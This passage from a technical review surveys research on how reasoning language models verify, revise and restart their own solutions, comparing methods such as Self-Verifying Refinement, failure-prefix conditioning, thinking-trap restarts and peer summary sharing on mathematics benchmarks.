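
It is unclear how much the verification prompts contribute. In REVES, training with only verification prompts lowered the one-answer score on AIME 2025 from 10.4% to 6.3%. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own solutions also made it better at solving problems. The REVES result comes from 30 problems, so it is weak evidence against that finding.

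### Learning when to stop

A model that can't tell when its answer is right may find the correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Over ten rounds of revision on GSM8K, the model in *SVR* reached a right answer at some point on 92.5% of the questions, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6% (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026).

Their method, Self-Verifying Refinement, trains a model to give a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1 with every solution. The program stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise, the model revises its latest draft, for up to ten rounds in total. In training, the model always goes through three rounds, and the reward depends on both the solutions and the verdicts. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, part of the reward is

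$$1-(c-y)^2$$

This term is highest on average when the model's confidence matches the true chance of the answer being right. A separate penalty applies when the model confidently approves a wrong answer, because that would end the process too soon.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.3% with this method and used about three rounds per question. When the same trained model stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the best average was 45.0%. The ability to keep a right answer therefore accounts for much of the gain.

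Self-Verifying Refinement, which used 8,560 tokens per question, also compared well with majority voting. A vote among ten answers from an ordinarily trained model scored 56.4% and used 17,500 tokens per question, while a vote among five scored 52.9% and used 8,800. However, the answers in the vote came from a weaker model, which averaged 42.7% on single answers, compared with 47.1% for a one-round version of Self-Verifying Refinement. A vote among answers from the better-trained model would have been a fairer comparison.

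The stopping rule still makes many mistakes. The model stopped early on 86.3% of questions, and its answer was wrong in about a third of those cases (29.9% of all questions). It stopped early with a right answer on the other 56.4%, which is almost exactly the overall accuracy, so the questions that used all ten rounds produced almost no right answers. A stricter confidence threshold didn't help, because the model then went on revising answers that were already right.

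### Training from the start of failed attempts

These methods teach a model to revise a finished answer. Failure-prefix conditioning instead teaches it to recover in the middle of its reasoning. The method makes use of questions that a model already answers correctly almost every time, which ordinarily teach it very little. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a question with pass rate $p$ has a weight in training of

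$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The weight is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and only 0.22 at 95%.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, took questions that a model nearly always got right and made them harder by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 7,500 training questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and chose 2,147 questions that it got right 121 to 127 times. For each question, they cut one failed attempt at every tenth of its length and kept the prefix from which the model succeeded closest to half the time. They then trained the model to continue from that prefix to a right answer.

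Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty questions gave 44.0%.

To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH-500 questions that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They gave each model the first 10% to 90% of one of its own failed attempts and had it continue 32 times. Accuracy fell in every model as this prefix grew, but it fell more slowly after training on failed prefixes, and the advantage held across the range of lengths. The table shows the results for the first 30% of an attempt, along with the same test on successful attempts.

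| Training | No prefix | 30% of a failed attempt | 30% of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary, same questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, medium questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed prefixes, near 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed prefixes, all cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The model in the third row is a useful control because it was about as accurate overall as the last two, but recovered from bad starts less well than the original model. General improvement therefore doesn't explain why the last two recovered better.

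The training also reduced the benefit of a good start. The gap between good and bad starts was 32 points for the original model and about 19 for the model in the fourth row. The trained model seems to rely less on its prefix, sound or not, much as fallback training in *Contextual Drag* made a model ignore good drafts as well as bad ones.

Each model continued its own failed attempts, so the trained model may instead have done better because its mistakes came later and fewer of them fell in the first 30%. Giving every model the same prefixes would show whether this explains the result. Kim and colleagues also tested only one small model, and only in mathematics.

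### Cutting before the mistake

A restart removes the mistake from the context, so the model doesn't have to overcome it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested restarts on competition problems with four reasoning models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. The paper defines a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that restricts the rest of the reasoning and survives later checks. A language model given the correct answers read 484 failed traces and found a trap in 89% of them.

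That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a wrong answer usually follows from a mistake the model never undid, and a judge given the right answer can nearly always find one. The labels also aren't fully reliable. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed with 93%, but in a larger set of 4,680 traces, the judge reported an unescaped trap in 406 even though they ended with the right answer. The researchers removed those traces from their training data.

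In a more informative experiment, Chen, Yu and colleagues cut traces just before the trap, at a later point where the model had tried to check or change its approach, or at a random point. The table gives the share of new continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Before the trap | At a later check | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
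| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Cutting before the trap worked best for all three models, which fits Wolf and colleagues' argument for finding the earliest error. But selecting failed traces also favours the earlier cut, because a later cut keeps more of the failed trace. The experiment lacked the most useful comparison, a restart from the question alone, so it can't show whether keeping the part before the trap is better than discarding the whole trace.

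The full method has to find the trap without knowing the answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a trace and predict where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to recover by itself. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, the program keeps the trace unchanged. If it is lower, the program cuts the trace before the trap and samples again. At 10% or less, the program also raises the temperature or adds a short instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

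With restarts, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion one and from 67.0% to 68.5% for the 20-billion one, but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for the 120-billion one. The restarts added 31% to the tokens used by four ordinary attempts. The baseline was the average accuracy of those four attempts, so the test doesn't show that restarting beats a majority vote among them, which would have added no tokens.

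### Useful work lost in a restart

If a model has completed several sound steps before its mistake, starting again from the question discards them. Cutting the trace just before the mistake keeps them, but a cut that is too late leaves the mistake in the prefix, and one that is too early loses some of the sound steps. In traces averaging 56 segments, the detector of Chen, Yu and colleagues picked the exact segment for 29% of the traps it detected and came within three segments for 55%.

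Restarts can lower accuracy more directly by discarding traces that would have succeeded. On four of the benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5% without restarts. When the program restarted at every trap it detected, accuracy fell to 69.1%. When it left alone the traces that seemed likely to recover, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Cutting the trace at a fixed point, whether a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, gave 72.6% to 73.1%, so the trained detector beat the best of these fixed cuts by less than a percentage point. For the smallest model, the detector beat a simple rule by about two points.

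These losses help explain the result for the largest model, which has 120 billion parameters. At its accuracy of 80.6%, the method breaks even only if it corrects failed traces at more than four times the rate at which it ruins successful ones. The model's errors were also harder to detect, as the detector found a trap in only 56% of its test traces, compared with 99% of those from the 4-billion-parameter model.

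### Sharing summaries between attempts

Another approach keeps the old reasoning but adds something to compare it with. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, by Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), first tests how well models recover from bad starts. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME 2024 problems that it sometimes solved and kept the first 15% of the tokens from a failed attempt at each. When the models continued from these starts, their accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they started from scratch. The researchers call this the Prefix Dominance Trap.

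As with other failed prefixes, selection alone could produce this drop. Rearranging the earlier formula for failed traces gives its expected size:

$$V(0)-E[V(t)\mid\text{failed}]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[V(t)]}{1-V(0)}$$

With a pass rate of 60%, selection would account for the whole 20-point drop if the chance of success varied between starts with a standard deviation of about 28 points.

To help models recover from a bad start, Luo and colleagues run several attempts in parallel. At regular intervals, the model summarizes each attempt in at most 256 tokens, and each attempt receives summaries from up to four others. With sharing, the drop after a bad start shrank from 19.88 to 7.81 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Summaries that differed from an attempt's own were generally more useful than similar ones, presumably because similar attempts are more likely to contain the same mistake.

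Sharing also improved ordinary performance. QwQ-32B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 67.4% to 72.0%, with about the same number of tokens. But much of the gain disappears if the final answer is chosen by a vote among the attempts. The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks with 70 problems in total.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model | One answer, alone | One answer, sharing | Vote among 32, alone | Vote among 32, sharing |
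|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7 billion | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

For the largest of these models, sharing raised the accuracy of single answers by 7.6 points but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 1.1 points, or one extra problem. Independent attempts with a vote also scored higher than single answers with sharing. Shared summaries seem mostly to move each attempt toward the answer that would have won the vote anyway. They could be more useful for tasks such as long proofs, where a program can't count matching answers.

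### Carrying less forward

A program can also limit how much of its earlier reasoning the model sees. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) train a model to reason in chunks of a fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the program clears the context and starts a new prompt that contains only a short piece of the previous chunk, such as its last tokens. The model has to learn to write whatever it will need into that piece.

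The main purpose is to save computation. *InftyThink+* (2026), which compares this method with its own, notes that the computation needed for a single long trace grows rapidly with its length. In a standard model, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Splitting 32,000 tokens into four separate chunks cuts this part to about a quarter.

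Clearing the context would remove an early mistake along with the arguments built on it, but the wrong result may be carried into the new context. In the pencil problem, the carried text might say that there are 74 pencils in total without including the faulty step, 7 × 12 = 74. The model could then discover the error only by working from the question again. Two methods from 2025, *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* and *Recursive Self-Aggregation*, reduce this risk by combining several drafts before the next round. If only one draft contains a mistake, the others provide alternatives, but a mistake that most drafts share is likely to be carried forward.

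Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of how much history to keep during repeated revision. DeepSeek-V3 revised plans on TravelPlanner, a travel-planning benchmark, with its last one, two or three answers in view, or all of them. Keeping only the latest answer gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Part of that advantage comes from the model having less to read, so the result doesn't prove that older drafts were misleading it.

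### Deciding without the answer

The methods differ in what they leave in the context and in how they decide to act.

| Method | Earlier work in view | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | The whole first answer | Nothing; the model always revises once |
| REVES | The latest answer and any feedback | Failed tests in programming, low confidence in mathematics |
| Self-Verifying Refinement | The latest draft and the model's verdict on it | The verdict and stated confidence |
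| Failure-prefix conditioning | The entire trace | Nothing; only training changes |
| Restarts at thinking traps | Everything before the predicted mistake | A separately trained detector |
| Learning from Peers | The attempt's own trace and other attempts' summaries | A fixed number of tokens |
| The Markovian Thinker | A short piece of the previous chunk | A fixed number of tokens |

A fixed schedule avoids the risk of misjudging an answer, but it treats sound and faulty reasoning alike. SCoRe addresses this by training the model to mostly leave right answers unchanged. Selective methods can save more computation, but they need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Program tests provide a fairly good signal, which is probably why REVES's gains hold up better in programming than in mathematics.

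A model can also get worse at checking its own work as revision continues. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that self-verification became less accurate over successive rounds. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes loops of checking and rewriting that stall because the verifier's scores keep rising while accuracy doesn't. The paper proposes training the verifier to catch the model's own errors.

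Long proofs may be a more favourable case, since a checker can examine each step instead of only the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model trained to assess its own proofs revised them up to seven times on shortlisted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs' scores rose substantially as the limit on revisions increased. When the model chose the best of 32 separately revised proofs for each problem, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. A verifier assigned these scores, so the result depends on how reliably it rejects convincing but faulty proofs.
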